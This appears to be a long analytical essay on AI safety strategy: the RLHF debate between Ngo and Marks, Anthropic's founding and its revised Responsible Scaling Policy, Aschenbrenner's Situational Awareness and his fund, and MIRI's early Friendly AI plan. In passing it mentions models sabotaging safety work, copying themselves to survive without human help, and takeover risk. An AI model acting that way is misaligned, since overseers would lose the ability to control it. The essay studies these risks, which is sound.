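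Marks thought Ngo treated those achievements as close to zero, and listed three ways in which the situation could be worse. Today's systems could cause a great deal of havoc but mostly do not. Many reason in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for tasks without a checkable answer, such as investigating how another AI behaved, whereas companies could have built systems that were good only at maximising something like profit. He thought all three advantages were probably due in large part to the choice of language models over other kinds of AI, and agreed with Christiano that this was a safer route than the likely alternatives.

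He also argued that starting with RLHF made scientific sense because researchers needed a simpler method to compare with debate. If they had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have known whether the debating helped or the model had just benefited from human judgements. But Marks agreed with Ngo that the argument about sudden jumps looked bad or half-baked in retrospect.

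His own hopes rest on people developing AI in successive generations and using each one to help make the next one safe. Even small improvements are then valuable, because a model that is slightly less likely to sabotage safety work is a slightly better assistant. But if the methods stop working above some level of ability, the earlier improvements may only have helped AI reach that level sooner.

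Ngo replied that many things had gone better than expected, but he put most of this down to luck. He would not try to calculate whether the benefits exceeded the costs, because he did not think anyone could do so reliably. He compared the labs to the powers that armed themselves before the First World War, each of which could give sensible reasons for its next step even though the whole situation was mad. He also warned that people can go on believing a plan like Marks's is working until an AI takes over, because they have no good measure of how close a takeover is.

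Marks instead compared himself to an engineer who improves the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes the army more effective. Ngo liked the analogy but replied that if the people who had set out to prevent the war all ended up improving weapons, nobody could tell any longer which of them were sincere. Marks had proposed testing his own sincerity by asking whether he would be glad for every AI developer to know about his research. He admitted that he published less of it than before, partly because some of it made Anthropic's models more valuable, and that this might be a bad sign.

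Another commenter argued that if Ngo wanted to discredit a whole approach for the harm it had done, he had to estimate that harm, which he had not done. Ngo replied that he did not feel able to show that an honest accounting would count against the researchers. He argued instead that their arguments were skewed and that they had not updated them properly. For example, he found it suspicious that Christiano had helped write the InstructGPT paper but did not mention its main result when defending RLHF.

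Ngo's case is therefore stronger on the researchers' reasoning than on its effects, and he partly softened his view of the reasoning too. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, no ally of the labs, had praised OpenAI's paper on summarising text with RLHF. Yudkowsky explained that he had liked the paper because the researchers knew the method would break under too much pressure and tried to measure how much it could take. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

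## Anthropic as a safety-focused company at the frontier

While OpenAI's alignment researchers were making language models easier to use, several people who had built those models stopped trusting OpenAI's leaders. In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a group of colleagues founded Anthropic, a competitor that they said would put safety first. They had watched OpenAI, a non-profit with a safety mission, set up a for-profit arm and take investment from Microsoft. Their decisions at Anthropic are evidence of whether experience changes this kind of strategy.

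### Leaving OpenAI

The journalist Karen Hao reports that several of the group complained about Sam Altman to individual board members. They thought he had settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance, while letting opponents believe they still had a say. Amodei first raised the idea of leaving with Jared Kaplan, who had led the discovery of scaling laws, and then with a small circle of colleagues. They decided that if they were going to leave, they had to do it soon. Scaling laws implied that training a leading model would cost more and more, so a company that started late might never catch up. Hao thinks Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed.

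People who only wanted to criticise OpenAI would have had no such deadline. Anthropic's founders seem to have concluded that the wrong people were running OpenAI, not that starting such a company had been a mistake. They kept the premise of OpenAI's Charter that advocacy alone would not give them enough influence.

They also turned to familiar backers. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind, led the first funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy, joined it. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who gave heavily to effective altruist causes, led the second. The early rounds fit Tallinn's aim of displacing investors who did not care about safety. But developing the models soon cost more than these backers could supply, and Amazon alone later invested $8 billion.

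Anthropic's founders chose a different legal structure from OpenAI's. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust was meant to choose most of its directors. This gives people outside the company some influence over who sits on the board. It does less to prevent staff and investors from refusing to follow the board, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

### Why build the models at all?

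The founders explained their reasoning in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published just over three months after ChatGPT. They expected very rapid AI progress and admitted that nobody knew how to make very powerful AI behave reliably. They thought researchers had to work on the largest models to find out, because some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and because methods such as debate work only on large models. Paul Christiano's experience supports the second reason, since debate had needed far larger models than he expected.

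Anthropic planned for three possibilities. If AI turned out to be easy to make safe, its research would mostly help people enjoy AI's benefits sooner. If it was hard but possible, the research might prevent a catastrophe. If it was essentially impossible, Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm. The third case might look like the first until very powerful systems existed, so Anthropic wrote that it should always act as if it might be in the third case unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

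Anthropic's founders saw that their strategy could backfire. They wrote that they had to avoid safety research that "accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated models. They called this a balancing act and gave no rule for deciding when they had gone too far in either direction. Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, a page of online notes, that they had also left out incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster, and the founders had not explained why they would resist.

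In the second part of the argument, which Amodei (2026) calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, good researchers join because of it, and competitors copy it to avoid losing researchers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is plausible, but the evidence is one chief executive's account of conversations that mostly took place outside Anthropic.

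Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Safety research requires a company to be near the frontier, but influencing rivals is a reason to lead it, which gives Anthropic a safety argument for almost any commercial success.

### What Anthropic said about advancing the frontier

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The company had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

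Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is the best evidence that its founders meant what they said. They had a model about half a year before ChatGPT started the AI boom, and they gave up a chance to start it themselves. But the public benefited from the delay only until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In the published wording, Anthropic expressed a wish and described a practice, but did not promise to stay behind the frontier. Some supporters still got the impression that it would not release models well ahead of its competitors'. In April 2023, a month after *Core views*, a pitch to investors leaked, and these supporters learned from the press that Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day.

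That July Anthropic released a model that could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. In March 2024 it released Claude Opus, which many programmers came to prefer for large projects. In October 2024 it became the first company to release an AI agent that could operate a web browser, though the test version worked poorly. Even a severe critic conceded in 2025 that none of these was a major advance on the best existing systems, so Anthropic could argue that it had kept to its stated intentions. But losing customers is enough to put pressure on a rival, even without a major advance. By late 2026 Amodei was writing that Anthropic had at times given up part of its "commercial lead" for its mission.

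### The promise to pause

Six months after *Core views*, Anthropic replaced some of these general intentions with rules. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic 2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels modelled on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A level 2 model, such as Claude at the time, showed only early signs of dangerous abilities. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic gave thousands of deaths caused directly by a model as an example of a catastrophe. Higher levels required better security against theft and better protection against misuse.

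Staff would test a model for the next level's dangers each time its effective computing power (which also counts improvements in method) had grown fourfold. They would set the tests to trigger a warning while the model still needed about six times as much effective computing power to reach the dangerous level. If a model triggered a warning before the protections were ready, training had to stop. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safety fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

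In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic also wrote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". An ordinary commercial race would plainly not justify a "substantial loosening", which Anthropic allowed for only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, and only after consulting governments.

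The rules were less firm than they looked, because Anthropic had not yet defined level 4 and its board could change the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic (2026) also lists some small lapses from the first year in its public log of changes, including tests finished three days late and tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. But the central promise remained in the policy through several revisions. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

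### The 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew that commitment. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also set public safety goals and said it would grade its own progress towards them, but described them as "not hard commitments".

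Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Two conditional promises to delay remain, both for models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is well protected, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. Anthropic itself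 judges whether the conditions hold, as OpenAI does for its promise to stop competing and help a safer project.

Anthropic also now allows itself to justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway, an argument it ruled out in 2023. The board and the trust must both approve a decision that relies heavily on this argument, and Anthropic must publish its reasoning.

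In a post about the revision, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped for clear danger thresholds that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this hope had failed. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models appeared before such studies were finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the strongest level of security against theft was "currently not possible".

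Anthropic learned some of this only by trying, especially how hard it is to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. It had less excuse for being surprised by competition. Tallinn and Karnofsky had discussed competitive pressure in 2011, and Anthropic had thought about dangerous rivals when it made the promise, as its footnote shows.

The employee who led the rewrite said that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The employee also accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. An outside commenter replied that if the commitment had been conditional all along, Anthropic could have written that down. The 2023 text supports the commenter, because the only explicit exception it makes for other developers' behaviour is for an extreme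 emergency. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Unlike the original policy, this does not oblige it to pause.

### A resignation, a stock offering and a delay

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Coxon as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon accused both of racing straight to AI that could improve itself.

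Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. The admission is unusually strong because Hubinger runs part of the work that was supposed to justify building the models.

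Two months later, on 19 November, Anthropic went public. It raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest initial public offering ever, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The centre organised a protest statement, which came out the day before the offering. According to the statement, quoted in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". More than 1,000 people have signed, including winners of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award. The signatories also include Beff Jezos, who is known for wanting faster AI development, so they cannot all have the same objection (Constantin, *'Not a safe AI company'*, 2026).

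On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei also wants lawmakers to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened.

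### The case against Anthropic

In a 2025 post on an effective altruism forum, a critic argued that Anthropic's leading researchers had acted from the start as "moderate accelerationists". According to the critic, they sped up AI by building the GPT models at OpenAI and then by founding a company that competed on capabilities, and they justified both steps on safety grounds. This argument does not depend on their having been reckless or insincere. The critic also rejected the defence that Anthropic was less reckless than OpenAI, because it could still be reckless.

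The critic saw a cycle in which people worried about safety support a new company because they have lost confidence in the last one. DeepMind's sale to Google led to the founding of OpenAI, and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft led to the founding of Anthropic, which then came to depend on Amazon. The critic thought the trust had not broken this cycle, because it had helped choose directors known for expanding technology companies, including Reed Hastings of Netflix, and the board's one fairly independent safety researcher had left. The critic also objected to Anthropic's lobbying against parts of a proposed California safety law.

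Part of this charge concerns what the founders did at OpenAI, and their actions there can't show that founding Anthropic was a mistake. The critic also gives Anthropic's technical safety work almost no weight, partly because they believe nobody will ever be able to control AGI well enough. Anyone who shares that belief should oppose every company that builds AGI, even the careful ones. Other readers have to weigh the safety work against the extra speed in AI development, and the critique is little help with that.

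A separate argument about the race applies whether or not control is possible. With three leading developers instead of two, each is less likely to finish first and so gains less from its own caution. It is also harder for three companies than for two to agree to slow down. This counts against founding Anthropic unless another company would have taken the third place.

Criticism based on Anthropic's own standards is harder for it to answer. In 2023 its founders wrote that they should act as if AI might be impossible to make safe until they had sufficient evidence otherwise. In 2026 its head of alignment science said there was no plan for superintelligence. Anthropic had also promised to pause if safety fell behind, but dropped that promise when it could still have kept it. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) does not claim to know whether it is right to build a dangerous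 technology because one can do it more safely than others. But So8res argues that people who choose to do so have an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to force them. The post describes a television interview in September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei replied that Coxon had not mainly been talking about Anthropic, which Coxon quickly denied.

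### The case for Anthropic

Defenders can point to safety work that a company with ordinary priorities might have skipped or done later. To meet its own level 3 rules, Anthropic built filters that detect and block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the full set of level 3 protections in May 2025. Anthropic credits the policy with forcing this work and says some other companies have since added similar filters. In October 2026, Anthropic also met one of the weaker goals nearly three months early by finishing an automated system for finding ways around its filters, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). However, Anthropic judged that success itself, and protecting against misuse is a different problem from the one Hubinger said there was no plan for.

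The evidence that rivals copied Anthropic's rules is stronger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic does not deserve all the credit, because it based its policy on proposals from several governments and on a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, were already developing. Its rivals may have responded to the same pressure. But Anthropic was first, and its example showed that a leading developer could adopt such rules and stay in business.

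Anthropic's influence on other companies can also weaken standards. If companies copied Anthropic's promises because it was a respected leader, they have a reason to copy its retreat from them. Thezvi reports that outsiders have asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

The most important defence for the future is that a leading company can help slow everyone down. A warning from people who would lose money by stopping is harder to dismiss than one from outsiders, and Amodei is now asking for legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The US government is even less willing to pause. Axios quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying in September, "We can't pause", because China would not.

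Nobody knows how much Anthropic could have achieved by negotiating with its competitors. In one online discussion, a commenter guessed that a serious attempt to coordinate with OpenAI and Google had about a 10 percent chance of success, and suggested hiring full-time professional negotiators. Another commenter put the chance at 1 or 2 percent. They worried about competition law and companies that would refuse to join, but still thought hiring negotiators was reasonable.

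The November delay shows that Anthropic will hold back a model without a rule that forces it to, but because investors welcomed the news, it is not yet evidence that the company will do so when the delay would badly hurt its business. Amodei has said that he may extend the delay in January if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security. Extending it while a competitor was overtaking Anthropic would be much better evidence for the defenders than the first six weeks.

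## Situational Awareness and the warnings to Washington

While the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to their fear of AI by building it, others have tried to get the US government to act. The best-known recent attempt is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked for the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and then on OpenAI's Superalignment Team. OpenAI fired him about two months before the essay appeared, according to Fortune (2025). The alleged reason, relayed in *jeffreycaruso's Shortform*, was that he had leaked information.

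### The forecast and the plan

Aschenbrenner extrapolated trends in computing power, spending and algorithms, and concluded that AI could do any remote job by about 2027. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AI to then speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later. Aschenbrenner (2024) expected superintelligence to give a country a decisive military and economic advantage. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, and predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

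His worry about China starts from how quickly algorithms improve. He put this improvement at half an order of magnitude a year, so the same computing power goes about three times as far after one year and ten times as far after two. He thought that if American labs kept their discoveries secret, their advantage could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. By his estimate, American export controls on AI chips made computing only about three times as expensive for Chinese labs.

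But the labs were not keeping their secrets. *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicted that they would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Thousands of people knew the important secrets, almost nobody vetted them, and some talked at parties. A spy could also copy a trained model, since it is a large file. Aschenbrenner most feared that China would steal a model able to do AI research just before such models set off very rapid progress. China could then run the model itself, and the United States would lose its lead.

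He wanted the lead partly for safety. A country one or two years ahead could spend some of that time making superintelligence safe, while a country one or two months ahead would have to rush through the most dangerous period. He thought only the government could provide enough security to protect the lead. Data centres would have to be guarded like military bases and have no outside connections, and researchers would need security clearances and constant monitoring.

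Some objected that all this would slow American labs. Aschenbrenner replied that it was better to keep a lead while working at 90 percent speed than to have everything stolen. No company would accept a 10 percent slowdown alone, because its rivals would overtake it, but the country would gain if they all did.

In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner called his position "AGI Realism". He argued that superintelligence was a matter of national security and that America had to lead. He ruled out a simple pause and wanted the United States to expand its power supply quickly to run the computers for AI.

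### How the warning could backfire

A lead in AI development makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of the extra time for safety work. A government that has just been told that AGI will decide who dominates the world may instead use that time to get further ahead.

The essay also had readers outside America. Aschenbrenner called it a "saving grace" that China's leaders had probably not yet grasped how much AGI would matter, and so had not turned their full espionage effort on the labs. But he wrote this in a public essay, where he also called superintelligence the most powerful weapon ever built. If Chinese officials read and believed it, he may have hastened the contest he was preparing for, a danger Legg had warned of in 2011.

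*Against Aschenbrenner* argues more broadly that the essay is "performative", meaning that it makes a dangerous race more likely by presenting one as a fact. The critique draws on the work of Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to humanity because they treated them as matters of national defence. Defenders of the essay can answer that Aschenbrenner didn't want a race and was only describing what he expected, but he also told Americans to win it.

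Whether a faster race would count as a backfire depends partly on what he was trying to prevent. In 2023 he reportedly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent, and he was also very worried about a permanent dictatorship. Someone with those beliefs could accept a somewhat higher risk of losing control of AI to reduce the risk of Chinese domination. Most people who had warned about AI before him would not accept that tradeoff.

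### Effects on policy

There is good evidence that many people read the essay. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, calls it required reading in Silicon Valley. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a check of its predictions carried out mostly by the AI model Claude, says the essay influenced many people's views of AI timelines and risks. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised it on social media, but she held no government office, so her praise tells us little about what officials did.

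There is also some evidence against a large effect on Washington. The forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025) that only a handful of people across all three branches of government understood what was going on, and that almost nobody took the companies seriously when they said they intended to build superintelligence. The group wanted the government to take AI more seriously, so it had a reason to stress how much work remained. Even so, its account is hard to reconcile with the idea that the essay had already transformed official thinking.

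The closest official match to the essay came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years and that the essay brought the idea into the mainstream. That is plausible, since the commission made its call only five months after the essay appeared, but the timing is circumstantial evidence. The comparison was also obvious enough that Altman and Hassabis had both thought of their own projects in similar terms years earlier. The commission can only make recommendations, so even a clear link would show influence only on advice to Congress.

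American officials were worried about China and AI well before June 2024. The government had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, a policy Aschenbrenner called prescient. He also cited the recent arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google, and quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already getting nightly downloads of American AI research. The concern was even older inside the AI labs. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that, as he understands it, Dario Amodei scaled up GPT-3 partly to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

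In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American reasoning models available. Politicians now had evidence besides Aschenbrenner's essay that China could compete. Amodei responded by arguing for export controls that would keep the United States ahead. In the week of R1's release, OpenAI and its partners went to the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. These companies had their own access to officials and a great deal of money at stake, and they would have made the case for American leadership even if Aschenbrenner had written nothing.

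The essay's contribution was probably to combine arguments that people had mostly made separately. It predicted a date for AGI, explained why theft would matter, and gave readers who already feared China a reason to care about superintelligence. This may have brought some proposals forward by months, but American policy would very likely have addressed competition with China without it.

### The fund and the $400 million

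The essay's effect on investment is much easier to trace. Aschenbrenner used its success to launch a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, in July 2024. Early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Aschenbrenner described the firm as a cross between a hedge fund and a think tank, and said investors could perhaps make 100 times their money if markets suddenly took AGI seriously.

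Aschenbrenner's fund gave him a financial interest in the forecast. Lawfare noted in its critique of the essay that he was raising money on the same thesis, and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) also identified him as an AI investor. He may still have been sincere, since anyone who believed the forecast would have had good reason to invest. But the fund's holdings would probably rise in value if more people came to expect AGI soon, so officials had a reason to seek a second opinion.

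Aschenbrenner started with about $225 million, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). He put most of it into companies that supply the AI industry, such as data-centre operators, memory-chip makers and power suppliers. The fund borrowed heavily, reportedly at four to one, and its assets grew past $20 billion. When those shares fell in July 2026, lenders demanded more security and the fund had to sell nearly all its public shares to the investment firm Citadel. It lost roughly two-thirds of its value in a month. Son gives a larger fall, from $45 billion in assets to around $10 billion, perhaps because that figure includes borrowed money.

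Ngo wrote in August that Situational Awareness had "just invested $400 million to disrupt a key chip production bottleneck". He gave this as an example of people in AI safety choosing the investments that speed up AI most. Stanciuc confirms that the fund made a $400 million bet barely a week after its collapse, so the amount and timing are well supported. The claim about the bottleneck rests on Ngo, who does not name the company or estimate how many more chips it might produce. New ways of making chips can take years to work and often fail. If this one succeeds, the investment could have an effect far out of proportion to its size, because a shortage at one stage of production limits every later stage.

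The fund's other holdings probably did less to speed up AI. An investor who buys existing shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, not the company, though a higher share price makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later. Private investments more often give a company new cash. By November the fund managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The $5 billion is the stake's value, and Anthropic may have received much less for it.

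Some people who fear AI more than Aschenbrenner does still defend investing in it. They argue that money will be especially useful in the years when AI matters most, and that one investor hardly moves the market. This is a fair defence of someone who puts their savings into a chip company, but it is weaker for a fund with billions of dollars and followers who study its filings for hints about which shares to buy.

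### Should people alert governments?

Aschenbrenner's essay is one example of trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously, which Ngo lists among the current strategies he expects to repeat old mistakes. He thinks people in AI safety often treat a race between America and China as the default and then look for ways to make it safer, which makes racing seem realistic and mutual restraint seem naive. He has also warned that ambitious political work has a worse downside than an ambitious start-up, which goes bankrupt if it fails. People who help to shape policy badly can do enormous harm, for example by concentrating power over AI in a way that makes a takeover easier.

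The histories of DeepMind and OpenAI give this worry some support. Someone who gives a warning cannot control what the listener does with it, and a government can do more with it than an investor can.

According to one reply to Ngo, alerting the US government is probably not a mistake, because it is one of the few ways to deal with reckless developers. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all promised to pause at the same danger threshold, they could not have made Meta or Musk's company xAI pause too. Their lead over both was small. In July 2024 a Meta model came within a point of one of Anthropic's best on an index of AI capabilities, and a year later xAI drew level with one of OpenAI's leading models. Governments can compel companies, although existing law does little of this. One criticism in the reply is that California's AI safety law makes xAI follow its own weak safety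 framework but does not require its models to pass a government test.

AI Futures Project makes a related argument that if the government does not understand AI, it leaves the future to the people who run the labs. Ngo distrusts those people too, so he wants the public and the field to hold them to account, but his critic doubts that this would work without real power behind it. The critic also accepts that preventing disaster would take far more political power than the alignment community has. A commenter on *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* also doubted that everyone could be persuaded that AI is likely to be catastrophic, but saw a somewhat better chance of making institutions more sensitive to risk.

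Another commenter asked Ngo how far he would take his caution, and whether people should dismiss superintelligence as hype in the hope of bursting the AI bubble. Someone else answered with three simple rules: say things that are true and important, don't hide your views, and don't speed up AI's capabilities. Under these rules, people may tell a senator that AI could kill everyone, but may not urge the senator to build it before China does, even for the sake of safety. The rules would have excluded much of Aschenbrenner's advice but not his warnings about weak security. They can't guarantee a good result, since a senator who hears only about the danger may still decide that America should build it first.

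By late 2026 the US government was paying attention to AI but had not settled on either restraint or an all-out national project. In September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in Transformer.

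Aschenbrenner predicted that national security officials would get involved. A task force under the intelligence director fits that prediction but falls well short of the government AGI project he expected by 2027 or 2028. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to pause on the grounds that China would not. Situational Awareness makes that argument too, but Amodei and others had made much the same one directly to officials.

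## MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute as groups that put research first

If the early AI companies went wrong because their founders acted before they understood their situation, groups that studied first should have done better. Two of the oldest are MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. MIRI came to work mostly on the theory of how to build a safe AI, while the Oxford institute did more strategy research.

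### MIRI's plan to build a safe AI

According to Wei Dai in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up AGI because he believed it would have good values by default. He later dropped that belief and planned for a small team to build a Friendly AI (FAI) powerful enough to change the world. An answer in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, apparently by Yudkowsky, says that success most obviously means "actually constructing an FAI", and that it would be very dangerous for MIRI not to be trying to do this.

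In October 2013, Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt questioned Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, about the plan. In the transcript (*A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Open Philanthropy, 2013), Yudkowsky says that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had little hope of handing safety results to another AGI project decades later, because he thought people had to design an AI for safety from the start. He did not think the project had to be at MIRI, but he thought its members would have to be far more worried than anyone then building AI.

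Muehlhauser had moved MIRI from strategy research to technical research at the beginning of that year. He thought nobody else would do the technical work, and that it attracted cleverer people and more interest from academics. He also expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to design a safe AI. Other groups, including the Future of Humanity Institute, had taken over the strategy research. MIRI had largely stopped strategy research almost three years before OpenAI began, so its record is a better test of studying AI theory first than of studying strategy first.

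Muehlhauser also said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower programs. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make such a system friendly after building it. If both were right, a careful team would take a slower route than its rivals, so it would need a long head start or some way to slow them down.

Dai's objections to the plan apply however hard alignment is. MIRI was relying on its own controversial answers to philosophical questions about what is good. It was also too small to find every hidden flaw in a design, especially if it worked quickly and in secret. Dai compares this with cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs and others have found years later that one of the assumptions was wrong. A cautious team would therefore never be confident enough to switch its AI on, so only a reckless team would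 do it. Even success would have given a few people enormous power without everyone else's consent.

The plan had defenders. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Dai quotes in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, expected a well-run small team to demand very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai answered that philosophers have almost never solved a significant problem completely enough to agree on the answer. A commenter on Dai's later post argued that the plan's supporters already knew it was very bad but thought every alternative was worse, including a large international project, which would also miss hidden flaws and give a few people too much power. Dai preferred to delay AI and meanwhile use biology to raise human intelligence. The commenter replied that more geniuses would speed up dangerous AI research as well as safety research.

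### Theory, secrecy and a public verdict

In 2014 MIRI published a research agenda on the foundations of agency. Most theories of decision-making treat the decision-maker as separate from the world, as a chess program is separate from the board. A real AI would be part of a larger world and would have to reason about itself. MIRI wanted a mathematical account of how such an agent could reason well. One result, logical induction, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved.

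In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), who was running MIRI by then, calls the purpose of this work "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gives the example of infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 until later mathematicians worked out clear concepts that a student can now learn. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such as "optimisation" and "alignment" before anyone built AGI.

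MIRI (2017) had explained how its research might help by reasoning backwards from a good future. People would need a long, stable period to work out what kind of future they wanted. Before that, somebody would have to end the time when AGI might destroy humanity. MIRI thought the most likely way was for a project to build an aligned AGI with only the abilities needed for a few engineering tasks that would remove the danger. The project would need trustworthy leaders, tight secrecy and enough of a lead to spend a lot of time on safety. MIRI did not believe any such project existed. MIRI's role was to look for approaches to AGI that people could understand and align, and to share what it learned with the leading developers.

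MIRI was still small. It spent about $1.9 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy was giving it $1.25 million a year, an eighth of what it had promised OpenAI. But donations were rising, and MIRI began hiring engineers for a second line of research. The engineers looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections used to train neural networks. They wanted methods that people could understand from the beginning, even if these performed much worse than ordinary machine learning at practical tasks.

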